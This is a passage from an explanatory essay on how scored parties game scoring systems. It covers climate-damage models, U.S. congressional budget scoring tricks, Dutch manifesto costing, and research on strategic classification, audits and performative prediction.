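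The other critique came from Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself. He argued that the study understated its uncertainty because regional economies tend to have good and bad years together. A hundred regions that move together provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. After correcting for this, he no longer found the results statistically significant.

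In a statement from PIK (2025), the authors said they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected both the data and the method. They now estimated a 17 percent income loss after 26 years, instead of 19 percent, with a wider range of uncertainty. *Nature* judged these changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the study on December 3, 2025. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

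Some critics suspected more than a mistake. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke quotes one named Hopper, who says he warned the lead author and *Nature*'s editors of problems and never got a reply. In another passage Pielke quotes, the writer asks why the network would adopt one paper's results when researchers who tried 800 plausible damage functions had got everything from large gains to large losses. There was also a conflict of interest, because PIK, the institute that produced the damage function, helped build the scenarios that used it. PIK scientists added new data from their models to those scenarios, according to PreventionWeb's *Newly published climate scenarios for the financial system*.

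None of this shows that anyone chose the result in advance. Faulty figures for Uzbekistan would be an unlikely way to rig a global estimate, and the authors accepted the criticism and agreed to the retraction. NGFS (2025) gave scientific reasons for choosing the function and noted that its earlier documents had described the function's limitations. Haste is a more likely explanation, because the network adopted a surprising result seven months after publication, before other researchers had published their checks. People may also examine a surprising number less closely when it supports what they already believe, but that would be hard to prove here.

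The network's response is easier to criticize. It had warned users in August that the study was in dispute, and after the retraction it asked them to take the news into account, but it left the scenarios in place. Pielke argues in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that it should have corrected the function immediately. Scenarios that include only the cost of moving to cleaner energy were mostly unaffected. The network set up an independent scientific committee and promised new long-term scenarios for the end of 2026. In late October, none were among the latest items on the NGFS publications list, so almost eleven months after the retraction, central banks still had a damage estimate based on the retracted *Nature* study.

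### Is it gaming?

Emitters have much less direct influence over these models than banks have over the models that set their capital requirements. A bank reports its own estimates of default, and an issuer can rearrange a pool of loans. IAMs use worldwide data on population, output and temperature. An oil company therefore has no figure of its own to misreport and no portfolio to adjust, and can change the results only by persuading whoever controls the assumptions.

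Documented attempts to move the numbers in climate-economy models are mostly open lobbying. In 2014 the Competitive Enterprise Institute and other free-market groups submitted a public letter on the Obama administration's estimates of the social cost of carbon. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Lowered Cost of Climate Change, GAO Finds* describes that figure as an industry target because agencies had used it to justify strict rules. Trump's 2025 order matched recommendations from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, according to The Daily Climate's *Key climate cost metric gets the axe*, which summarizes a ProPublica report. These cases show that outside groups wanted a lower figure or none and that the government sometimes agreed, but not that a company or a state secretly altered an input.

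The record mainly shows model owners choosing contested assumptions. EPA has been in an unusually strong position because it writes climate rules, calculates their benefits, and developed the estimates introduced in 2017 and 2023. Each side accuses the other of abusing that power. The Institute for Policy Integrity calls the 2017 changes "manipulations". When EPA announced that it would revisit the Biden administration's figure, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin said that administration had used it "to advance their climate agenda".

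The U.S. government's estimate of the social cost of carbon rose under Obama and Biden and fell or disappeared in each of Trump's terms. Officials who started from the answer they wanted would produce this pattern, but so would sincere ones, because voters who think a government should count only harm to its own citizens tend to elect officials who agree. GAO attributes the 2017 change to the new executive order and the guidance it invoked, and officials announced the new assumptions openly.

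Under the definition used for other model owners, these choices would be gaming only if officials made them to get a particular score, and the public evidence doesn't establish that. "Contested assumptions" is a more accurate description, but no more reassuring to anyone who has to rely on the figure. The highway safety agency's $7 figure is perhaps the most suspicious case. After a court ruled that the value was not zero, the agency included zero in its average, which halved the result. But the agency published its arithmetic, and its zero was an estimate of damage in the United States alone.

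The dispute over the baseline in congressional budget scoring is similar. In both cases, an administration or legislature that changes an assumption could publish the old score alongside the new one and show the effect of each change separately. American states can also guard against federal changes by keeping their own figure. GAO found that California, Minnesota and New York had developed values based largely on the federal estimates that Trump withdrew in 2017.

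## How do lawmakers and parties write proposals to suit the scorekeeper?

Unlike a company that wants a lower social cost of carbon, a lawmaker who wants a lower cost estimate can rewrite the bill. Budget scoring is the closest precedent for scoring AI policy because both involve scoring a proposal whose author has a reason to game the score.

Sarin's *Broken Budgeting* cites a study by Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck, who found that drafters in the US Congress "routinely change bill text to bring legislation within a budgetary goal". One drafter told them that in tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score". A rewrite can make a bill cheaper, which is one purpose of scoring. It can also move costs to where the estimate doesn't count them, without reducing them.

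### How a score can block a bill

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), its nonpartisan scorekeeper, in 1974. *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office* (Saldin, 2014) describes how it scores a bill. Once a committee has approved the text, CBO estimates how the bill would change federal spending and revenue over the next ten years if the government carried it out as written. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation supplies the tax estimates. CBO measures the changes against a current-law baseline, a projection that generally assumes today's laws will stay as they are. If a tax cut is due to expire in three years, the baseline assumes it will expire, even if Congress is widely expected to extend it.

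The estimates are rough. The scorekeepers estimated that President Biden's plan for universal preschool would cost $109 billion over ten years, a figure that depended on guesses about how many states would join and how many parents would enrol their children. Sarin explains that CBO presents such figures as the middle of a range, but the budget rules require a single number.

The rules matter most for reconciliation bills. Most major bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but debate on a reconciliation bill has a time limit, so a simple majority can pass it. In return, the bill has to meet budget targets that Congress sets beforehand and satisfy the Byrd rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), if a section of the bill would increase the deficit in any year after the budget period, a senator can object to the provisions responsible.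 They come out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep them. Whether a party with 51 votes can pass a large tax cut may therefore depend on the bill's score.

### Premiums first, benefits later

A ten-year estimate favours any programme that collects money before it pays any out. Suppose a new insurance scheme takes in $10 billion a year in premiums from the start and pays $15 billion a year in benefits from year six. Over ten years it collects $100 billion and pays $75 billion, so it scores as a saving of $25 billion. But it loses $5 billion a year from year six, and the losses continue after the estimate ends.

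The CLASS Act, part of President Obama's 2010 health law, worked in a similar way. It set up voluntary government insurance for long-term care, and members had to pay premiums for five years before they could claim. Saldin reports that CBO credited it with $72 billion in savings, more than half of the health law's $132 billion total. Democratic senator Kent Conrad called it a "Ponzi scheme of the first order". Healthy people had little reason to join, so premiums would have kept rising as a larger share of members needed care. The administration gave up on the programme nineteen months after the law passed, and Congress repealed it at the start of 2013.

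Saldin argues that the programme's advocates chose the five-year wait to get a good score, because earlier plans for long-term care had failed over their cost. A waiting period also has a legitimate purpose, since it discourages people from joining only when they already need care. But private insurers rarely make customers wait more than 100 days, and five years is half of the scoring period.

Lawmakers use some devices only to improve a bill's score. In 2015 Congress moved the due date for certain pension insurance premiums in 2025 from October 2 to September 15. The government's financial year ends on September 30, so this shifted $2.6 billion from the eleventh year of the estimate to the tenth, where it counted as savings, even though companies would pay the same premiums 17 days earlier. The example comes from *Playing By the (Budget) Rules*, a catalogue of 20 such devices by the Committee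 for Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits.

### A tax cut that expires on paper

A permanent tax cut that costs $150 billion a year would cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, which would break a limit of $1.35 trillion. If it expired after nine years, it would cost exactly $1.35 trillion and stay within the limit. The expiry date would also get it past the Byrd rule, because the tax cut would cost nothing after the tenth year.

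President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts gained both advantages. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiration and Extension of the Individual Income Tax Cuts* puts their estimated cost at about $1.35 trillion between 2001 and 2011. Congress set all of them to expire by the end of 2010 to avoid breaking the Byrd rule, although the rule would have allowed them to last until the budget period ended in 2011. Ending them earlier made room for more tax cuts under the limit, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Four Timing Gimmicks That Could Disguise Fiscally Irresponsible Individual Tax Reform*.

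The law also introduced many of the cuts gradually. A cut that grows evenly to full size over ten years costs about half as much in that decade as one that starts at full size. Reducing and eventually repealing the estate tax was estimated to cost $138 billion over ten years, including $54 billion in the last year. Ten years at that final rate would have cost $540 billion. Bill Thomas, the Republican who chaired the House committee on taxes, said such devices let Congress put "a pound and a half of sugar into a one-pound bag".

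Researchers have to infer the motives of banks and rating agencies, but Dan Bartlett, Bush's communications director, stated the motive here openly. He explained that "once you get it into law, it becomes almost impossible to remove it". He was largely right. In 2010 Congress extended all the tax cuts, and at the start of 2013 it made 82 percent of them permanent, both times without covering the cost.

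CBO's score was correct for the bill it received, because a tax cut that really ended in 2010 would have cost about that much. But the bill did not describe what its sponsors planned to do. Strategic framing does not change a proposal's effects, whereas an expiry date changes the legal text, and the sponsors rely on a later Congress to remove it.

Bush's next large programme also came in just under its limit. He had set a ceiling of $400 billion over ten years for adding prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and in 2003 CBO put the cost at $395 billion. Little more than $10 billion of that fell in the first two years combined, compared with $65 billion in the tenth. A new programme needs time to start, so the slow beginning is weak evidence of gaming. It is more troubling that the administration had its own estimate of $534 billion, based on different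 assumptions, which the public learned of only after Bush had signed the law. Saldin thinks the bill would probably have failed if Congress had known, since it passed the House very narrowly.

### Programmes meant to be renewed

In 2021, Democrats used short lifetimes on the spending side, writing their Build Back Better bill so that many of its social programmes would end after a few years. Two senior Republicans asked CBO what the bill would cost if these programmes became permanent. CBO's director replied that December in *Budgetary Effects of Making Specified Policies in the Build Back Better Act* (Swagel, 2021). The table shows how much four of the largest items in that reply would add to the deficit between 2022 and 2031.

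| Policy | Last year in the bill | Cost as written | Cost if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger child tax credit | 2022 | $185 billion | $1,597 billion |
| Child care and preschool | 2027 | $381 billion | $752 billion |
| Health insurance subsidies | 2025 or 2026 | $74 billion | $220 billion |
| Larger tax credit for low earners | 2022 | $13 billion | $135 billion |

With all the requested changes, the bill would have added $3.0 trillion to deficits instead of $0.2 trillion, counting interest and the extra revenue from stricter tax enforcement. The child tax credit accounts for more than half the difference. Its cost rises steeply partly because an older, smaller credit was due to shrink after 2025, so keeping the larger one would have cost more each year from then on.

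The higher figure isn't a neutral forecast either, because Republicans chose which policies to extend and the calculation assumes that Congress would never raise a tax or cut other spending to pay for them. Congress also lets some temporary programmes end. It enlarged the child tax credit for 2021, and the increase lapsed when Build Back Better stalled in the Senate. Anyone judging a temporary programme needs both figures and some idea of how likely renewal is.

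### Two baselines for one bill

In 2017 Republicans again set tax cuts for individuals to expire, this time at the end of 2025, which helped keep the official cost below $1.5 trillion. As that date approached, they wanted to make the cuts permanent. This would have been very expensive on the usual baseline, so they used a different one.

The Senate's budget plan allowed the chairman of its Budget Committee to put current tax policy into the baseline. He had the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assume that 26 expiring provisions of the 2017 law would continue anyway, so extending them added nothing to the bill's estimated cost. CBO (2025) estimated that the Senate's tax and spending bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion over ten years on this baseline. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported that the same bill would increase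 deficits by nearly $3.3 trillion on the usual baseline. The choice of baseline changed the score by about $3.8 trillion.

| What CBO estimated | Usual baseline | Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Senate bill, June 2025 | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Saves $508 billion |
| Its Finance section, which held the tax cuts | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Saves $0.3 trillion |
| Does the Finance section increase deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |
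| Law as enacted, July 2025 | Adds $3.4 trillion | Saves $366 billion |

The figures in the second and third rows determined whether the bill could pass by simple majority. The budget plan allowed the Finance section to increase deficits by up to $1.5 trillion, and the Byrd rule barred it from increasing deficits in later years. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a Congressional Budget Office letter to Jeff Merkley, the Budget Committee's senior Democrat, shows that the section failed both tests on the usual baseline and passed both on the new one. When senators dispute a bill's cost, the Senate's presiding officer relies on the Budget chairman's figures. Lynch (2026) gives the final law's scores on both baselines.

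John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, defended the new baseline as more realistic and pointed out that a Democratic chairman had used a similar one in 1977. Merkley answered that Republicans were "trying to rewrite the rules" instead of their budget, according to Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025). Thune had a point about realism, because Congress had extended nearly all of Bush's tax cuts, and a baseline that assumed they would expire would have been a poor forecast.

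Using one baseline to pass a tax cut and the other to renew it can leave some of the cost uncounted. If Congress enacts a cut of $100 billion a year for eight years, the usual baseline gives a cost of $800 billion. If it then makes the cut permanent on a baseline that already includes it, the second score is zero, and the cost from the ninth year onward never appears in any estimate. Some years earlier, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget had suggested that CBO score temporary policies as permanent unless Congress says otherwise, but only for new laws, because some costs would never be counted if the method were applied to existing ones.

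In 2025 the Senate majority was both proposer and model owner, since it wrote the bill and chose the baseline. CBO remained an independent scorer and published the results under both baselines, so anyone could see how much the choice changed the score, but the bill still passed.

### What the rules achieved

The Byrd rule has had mixed effects. In 2003 it stopped an amendment that would have ended some tax increases in 2015, two years after the budget period, without covering the later cost. In 2017 it helped lead Congress to pair a cut in the corporate tax rate with other changes that raised revenue from companies, which allowed the cut to be permanent. Congress did not do the same for individuals' tax cuts, so it gave those cuts an expiry date. The rule was meant to prevent long-term deficits, but it also gave lawmakers a reason to write temporary laws that they hoped to renew.

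A second rule, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, was supposed to make Congress cover the cost of new laws. The White House budget office records the average yearly effect of each law on two scorecards, one for five years and one for ten. A law that adds $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten counts as $2 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $4 billion a year on the ten-year one. If either scorecard shows a net cost at the end of a session of Congress, the president must order automatic spending cuts equal to the larger amount.

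No president has ever had to order the spending cuts that the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act requires when a scorecard shows a net cost, because Congress has kept costs off the scorecards or erased them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), 82 measures between 2010 and 2025 kept some or all of their effects off the scorecards, and five laws erased balances that had already accumulated. These excluded and erased effects total $17.07 trillion on the ten-year scorecard and include tax cuts as well as emergency spending during the pandemic. Pay-as-you-go may still have discouraged lawmakers from writing some bills, but these figures don't measure that effect.

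The size of the penalty helps to explain why Congress always cancels it. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects* (August 2025) that the new tax law would require $415 billion in cuts the next year. The 2010 act limits cuts to Medicare to 4 percent, or $45 billion, and exempts Social Security and most programmes for people on low incomes. That left about $120 billion that could be cut elsewhere. Making every cut the act allowed would have covered only 40 percent of the required amount. In November 2025, Congress set both scorecards to zero.

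Rules against particular tricks have worked better. The 2010 act barred the CLASS programme's savings from the scorecards. In the 1990s, Congress sometimes ordered CBO to score a bill in a certain way, and by 1999 these orders were changing the projections for a single year by $16 billion or $17 billion. In 2000 Congress allowed members to object to the practice, which Saldin says then largely disappeared. But the 2025 baseline gave lawmakers another way to instruct the scorer, with far more money at stake.

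The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget proposes more general tests, one of which would bar bills from increasing the deficit in the tenth year. This would catch a tax cut that starts small and grows. It would probably have missed the CLASS programme, which CBO expected to start adding to deficits a few years after the first decade. It would also miss a tax cut that expires in year nine, so lawmakers would need to combine the test with the proposal to score temporary policies as permanent. A majority that can change the baseline could probably get around both rules.

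### The Dutch manifestos

In the Netherlands, the CPB has calculated the effects of parties' election manifestos since 1986, when three parties took part and the report ran to 25 pages. For the March 2021 election, ten parties submitted 1,457 measures. The CPB worked through them in three months and published 370 pages.

The bureau later reviewed its own work in *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), which included interviews with seven parties, five ministries, four journalists and three outside experts. Several interviewees saw a risk of "gaming", meaning that parties adjust their measures to suit the calculation. Some also said that parties submit measures they don't really support, or leave out ones they do. The evaluation includes no count of how often either happens.

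The bureau's reply resembles the argument that much of what regulators call gaming is compliance. If its models describe the economy well, a party that tailors its plans to them ends up with better plans. The harm comes when a party exploits something unrealistic in a model. The CPB therefore checks whether measures and results are plausible and repairs any weak spots it finds. In 2021 it also replaced its figures for long-term economic effects with arrows. A party can't tune its programme to gain an extra tenth of a percentage point if the report shows only an upward arrow, although it may still try to turn a flat arrow into a rising one.

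Several of the CPB's rules guard against tactics that work in Washington. Parties can generally submit only permanent measures, so they can't make a programme look cheap by ending it after a year. The bureau sets the same baseline and economic assumptions for every party. CBO takes a bill's text as written, but the CPB broadly checks whether a measure is legal and practicable. Such a check might have caught the CLASS programme before CBO credited it with any savings.

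Each of these rules caused disputes. The CPB allows exceptions for measures that really are temporary, but parties found its decisions about them unclear or arbitrary. One party left out a temporary measure because it thought the rules forbade it, then saw the CPB accept the same measure from a rival. For 2021 the CPB also let parties book up to €20 billion in temporary spending as an alternative to a national investment fund, a limit that parties and ministries considered arbitrary. Some parties thought the CPB was too strict in judging practicability, while ministries thought it was too generous.

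The common baseline assumes that health spending will keep growing as a share of the economy while most other public spending shrinks, because that is what existing policy implies. Several interviewees thought the projected health spending was too high or that the baseline favoured health over everything else. They also found the baseline hard to understand, which gives an advantage to parties that have been through the process before. One party and one expert asked the CPB to give newcomers more help.

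Other measures earned no credit because nobody could estimate their effects. The CPB's guide to health care options marked many of them as unknown, and the final calculation counted these as zero savings. The bureau counted the budgetary effects of health measures but not any gains in health, and it treated education, like research, as a cost with no return. Sarin makes the same complaint about American scoring, which she says is biased against spending on children because they won't be working and paying taxes within ten years. She worked in the Biden administration's Treasury and has a side in that debate, but the Dutch interviewees reached a similar view of their own system.

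A party that expects a bad score can also decline to take part. Three of the parties the CPB approached for the 2021 election did so. Forum for Democracy, a far-right party, took up an offer to have large reforms calculated in advance but was not among the ten parties in the final report. The participants had held 82 percent of the seats in parliament, compared with all of them in the edition for 2003 to 2006. Voluntary scoring can miss the proposals that most need checking, though the evaluation doesn't give these parties' reasons for not taking part.

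The CPB decided to keep most of its approach for later elections. It would continue to show each party's spending plans as totals that include the baseline, because readers found these easier to interpret than changes from the baseline. It would limit the calculations it does in advance, which had created too much work, and explain its rules to parties earlier. It also planned to reconsider its measures of long-term public finances, which few people had been able to use. The evaluation suggested rethinking the whole design, including whether simpler rules could still give enough insight into what parties intend.

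### The case for scoring anyway

Almost everyone the CPB interviewed thought the exercise was worth doing, mainly because it forces parties to be specific. A party that promises lower taxes and better schools has to name the tax, the year and the amount. Journalists and ministries use the results as a reference, and parties use them when they negotiate a coalition. A party also can't easily submit a plan it doesn't believe in, because its own members and the press can compare the submission with the manifesto.

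More than a third of the roughly 550 options in the bureau's published policy guides appeared in the parties' submissions. This suggests that parties choose measures whose effects somebody has studied, but it could equally mean that they choose measures whose scores they already know. All seven parties that agreed to be interviewed had taken part, so the evaluation lacks the views of parties that refused to take part.

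The American evidence for the defence comes from particular bills. Before CBO existed, President Lyndon Johnson deliberately understated the future cost of Medicare and had his allies rush it through Congress in 1965. Later sponsors have faced an independent estimate, and sometimes they have improved a bill to get a better score. In early 2010, Democrats revised their health bill so that CBO would find it reduced deficits in its second decade as well as its first, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The senators who wrote a 2013 immigration bill did the same. Both groups redrafted to reach a score, but that score covered the second decade, when sponsors usually hide costs.

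The CLASS programme provides some support. CBO warned that it would add to deficits "in a large and growing fashion" soon after the first ten years. Under pressure from senators led by the Republican Judd Gregg, Congress barred the programme from starting until the government certified that it would stay solvent for 75 years. The government never could, so taxpayers never had to rescue it. But the condition did not change the health law's ten-year score, which still counted $72 billion in savings.

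## Can a scoring rule be designed for people who will respond to it?

The CPB repairs weak spots in its models as it finds them. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether a scorer can do better by predicting how people will respond to a rule before choosing it.

### Improvement and appearance

Suppose a score is the sum of real improvement, a, and mere appearance, b, and the scorer sees only the total. Each point is worth 1 unit of effort to the scored party. Improvement takes a²/2 units of effort and appearance takes b²/6, so each extra point takes more effort than the last, and appearance takes a third as much effort as the same amount of improvement. The scored party adds each until another point would take more effort than it is worth, which happens at a = 1 and b = 3. The score is 4, but only 1 of those points comes from real improvement.

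If everyone had these costs, gaming would do little harm, because the scorer could subtract 3 from every score. But a rival might find improvement easier, at a²/4, and appearance harder, at b²/2. That rival chooses a = 2 and b = 1 and scores 3, so it loses even though it has improved twice as much.

Lowering the stakes doesn't solve this. If each point is worth half as much, everyone halves both kinds of effort. An audit can reduce only the effort spent on appearance. Suppose the scorer audits a quarter of cases, removes any points earned through appearance and deducts the same number again as a penalty. A point of appearance then gains 1 three times in four and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The original party cuts b from 3 to 1.5 and leaves a at 1.

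With these audits, the two parties tie at 2.5 before any deductions. Auditing a third of cases would put the rival ahead, and if half were audited, neither party would gain from appearance. In general, if the scorer audits a share p of cases and the fine is f times the points removed, the original party chooses b = 3 × (1 − p(1 + f)), or zero if that is negative. A scorer that can audit only a quarter of cases could eliminate gaming with a fine of three times the points removed. These results assume that the auditor can tell improvement from appearance.

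### Moving first

*Strategic Classification*, by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, treats scoring as a game. The scorer first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then spend money or effort to change what the scorer sees. The scorer wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything, so it looks for the rule that does this best after everyone has responded.

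The paper's example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books that no one reads. Suppose the school wants children whose homes had at least 100 books to begin with, a book costs $10, and a place is worth $1,000 to every family. Each family will then buy up to 100 books to get in. With a pass mark of 100, everyone gets in. With a pass mark of 200, only families that started with at least 100 books can reach the mark for $1,000 or less, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

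This accuracy costs deserving families money. A family with 120 books has to buy 80 more, for $800. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that the threat of gaming forces such extra effort even on people the scorer could already have identified as qualified. The method also depends on knowing what gaming costs and what a place is worth. A richer family that values a place at $2,000 could start with no books and still get in.

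Hardt and colleagues prove that raising the threshold gives a nearly optimal result when the cost of a change is the difference in price between the old state and the new one, as it is with books. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But they had to assume those costs, such as what a spammer loses by removing a link to malware.

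A scorer could keep its rule secret instead, which Leitner and Williams found can help a regulator that also makes its test easier. But the scorer then has to guess what people believe about the rule. If the school hides its pass mark of 200 and families think it is 150, a family with 120 books will add only 30, and the school will reject a child it wanted. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) proves that small misunderstandings can make a rule fail completely if the scorer assumes that people know it. The case for secrecy also depends on what the scored party can change. In *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, Zhao recommends that regulators disclose more about a stress test's models when banks are more inclined to manipulate their reports.

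### Rewarding the right effort

Raising the pass mark treats every response as gaming, but a good rule can also lead people to improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study when this happens in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks, but not how the student earned them. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

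Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If the two marks count equally, studying adds 2 points to the final grade and cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. If the test counts for 80 percent, cheating adds 2.4 points, so the student cheats. Studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

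Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. A student who splits an hour between them gains 2.5 points on each mark, which is better than studying however the teacher weights the marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher marks can encourage the desired effort if the student can replace it with something that produces better marks. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the marks is enough.

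A scorer in that position needs better measurements or a way to make gaming harder. This is a reason to score a bill's second decade as well as its first, since a real saving can improve both figures, whereas delaying an insurance scheme's benefits improves only the first. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass marks and to people who don't fully understand the rule or which efforts affect which measurements.

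### How much to audit

Without audits, a scorer may have to ignore a useful measurement because people can fake it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how checking claims can make such a measurement usable again. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate her assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1. If she is caught exaggerating, she loses the loan and incurs a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2.

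Earning the credential costs the applicant 0.6. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she lies. With a 40 percent chance it is 1.0, so she earns the credential. The two costs are equal at a 20 percent chance, so raising it from 5 to 19 percent would not change her choice. In the earlier model, by contrast, every extra audit reduces appearance a little, because the fine grows with the amount of appearance.

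By the same reasoning, the penalties for understating trading risk are too weak, because a bank can still gain from understating it even when the supervisor counts every exception.

Whether an applicant lies depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so rare audits with heavy penalties can deter her as well as frequent audits with light ones. The two policies have different effects on honest applicants who are wrongly accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers heavy penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more audits. They also find that welfare is highest when audits are just strong enough to deter gaming.

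A scorer with a limited budget also has to decide whom to audit. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that when everyone above a threshold receives a benefit, the best policy is to audit people above it at random, apart from those who are obviously lying or truthful. If the scorer audited only suspicious cases, careful cheats would learn how to avoid an audit.

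### When a score changes what it predicts

A score can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such a prediction performative. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the latest data. A model is at a stable point when retraining it on the data it helped produce leaves it unchanged.

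A stable model need not be the most accurate one, as a variant of the paper's coin-flip example shows. A bank has equal numbers of strong and weak borrowers. If it forecast a 50 percent chance of repayment for everyone, 70 percent of the strong borrowers and 30 percent of the weak ones would repay. But the forecast affects the interest rate, so for every 4 points the forecast moves away from 50, the repayment rate moves 1 point in the same direction.

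The bank first forecasts that 70 percent of strong borrowers will repay, and 75 percent do. It retrains its model and forecasts 75 percent, and 76.25 percent repay. With repeated retraining, the repayment forecasts settle at 76.7 percent for strong borrowers and 23.3 percent for weak ones, which match the actual repayment rates.

Yet the bank's average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170 if it forecast 90 and 10 percent. The actual rates would then be 80 and 20 percent, so each forecast would be off by 10 points, but the more extreme forecasts would make individual borrowers easier to predict. The bank's accuracy would improve because more weak borrowers would default. A scorer that can influence outcomes therefore shouldn't treat accuracy as its only goal.

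Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence is small enough and its measure of error meets some technical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids the usual conditions by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. This can take many rounds of deployment, which *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce. A budget office that publishes one estimate for a bill has few rounds to learn from.

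Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models whose forecasts strongly influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a video's quality might add 1 to its viewing time, and each point of forecast might add 2 because the website promotes videos with high forecasts. Retraining would then produce forecasts of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Hardt adds a penalty for large forecasts. With a penalty of 3, each new forecast is a quarter of the observed viewing time, and the forecasts settle at 0.5, half of what the video's quality adds.

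The level is wrong, but the ranking of videos is right if forecasts affect all of them equally. If promotion helps some videos more than others, the ranking can be wrong too. Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote, and works out when the original model's influence disappears.

Testing a performative model is also difficult. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) show that in the worst case, the people in the scorer's sample make the model's predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The model then looks most reliable on the sample the scorer used to check it.

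### When a regulator should look away

Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, show that when banks supply the models, a regulator's looking at every model they have can backfire even if looking costs nothing, because a bank may respond by finding out less.

In their example, with the amounts scaled up, a bank has $100 million in cash and owes $100 million. It can spend the cash on a project that pays $200 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. There are four equally likely situations. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, and the project's value is its average gain to shareholders and lenders combined.

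| Situation | Chance of success | Bank's other assets | Project's value | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30 | −80 | −17 |
| B | 40% | 30 | −20 | +22 |
| C | 40% | 80 | −20 | −8 |
| D | 80% | 100 | +60 | +60 |

Shareholders can gain from a bad project because lenders bear part of the loss. In situation B, the project has a 60 percent chance of failing, in which case lenders recover only $30 million of their $100 million. That shifts an average of $42 million from lenders to shareholders, which turns a loss of $20 million into a gain of $22 million. Shareholders therefore want to invest in B and D, while the regulator wants the bank to invest only in D.

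The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation, or a crude one that reveals only whether it is A. If the regulator will see everything and the bank builds the detailed model, the regulator allows the project only in D, which is worth an average of $15 million to shareholders. If the bank builds only the crude model, the regulator allows the project in B, C and D, because its average value across them is positive. This is worth $18.5 million to shareholders, so the bank chooses the crude model. The average gain to shareholders and lenders together is then just $5 million.

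If the regulator promises not to look, the bank builds both models. It shows the regulator the crude one and uses the detailed one to avoid investing in C. The joint gain doubles to $10 million. But if the bank owes only $80 million, it can shift less of the loss to lenders, so it builds the detailed model even when the regulator sees everything. In that case the regulator should look, because the bank invests only in D and the joint gain is $15 million.

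Leitner and Yilmaz find more generally that full monitoring is best when a bank gains a great deal or very little from better information. A bank that gains a great deal will produce the information anyway. One that gains very little would produce it only if the regulator rarely monitored it, and then the regulator would learn almost nothing. For banks between these extremes, the regulator does better to limit its monitoring. Penalizing a bank for knowingly making a bad investment has a similar drawback, since the bank can avoid the penalty by not investigating.

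The argument depends on the regulator keeping its promise, which could be hard after a bank has failed and the press has learned of an undisclosed model. The argument also shows only that monitoring can reduce information, not how often this happens at real banks. A government that made every proposer hand over its internal analysis could face the same problem, because some proposers might stop commissioning analysis.

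### Asking about the disagreement

Even a regulator that can see a whole model may not understand it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator that sees only a simple summary of a lender's complex model. The regulator can restrict what the summary shows, but the lender is free to choose everything else about the model.

Most tools for explaining models summarize their average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator should instead ask about the part of the model where the regulator's and lender's aims differ. In their example, an employer worries that a hiring manager's software treats women unfairly because of gaps in their careers. A summary of how the software uses college degrees might describe more of its behaviour but would not address this worry.

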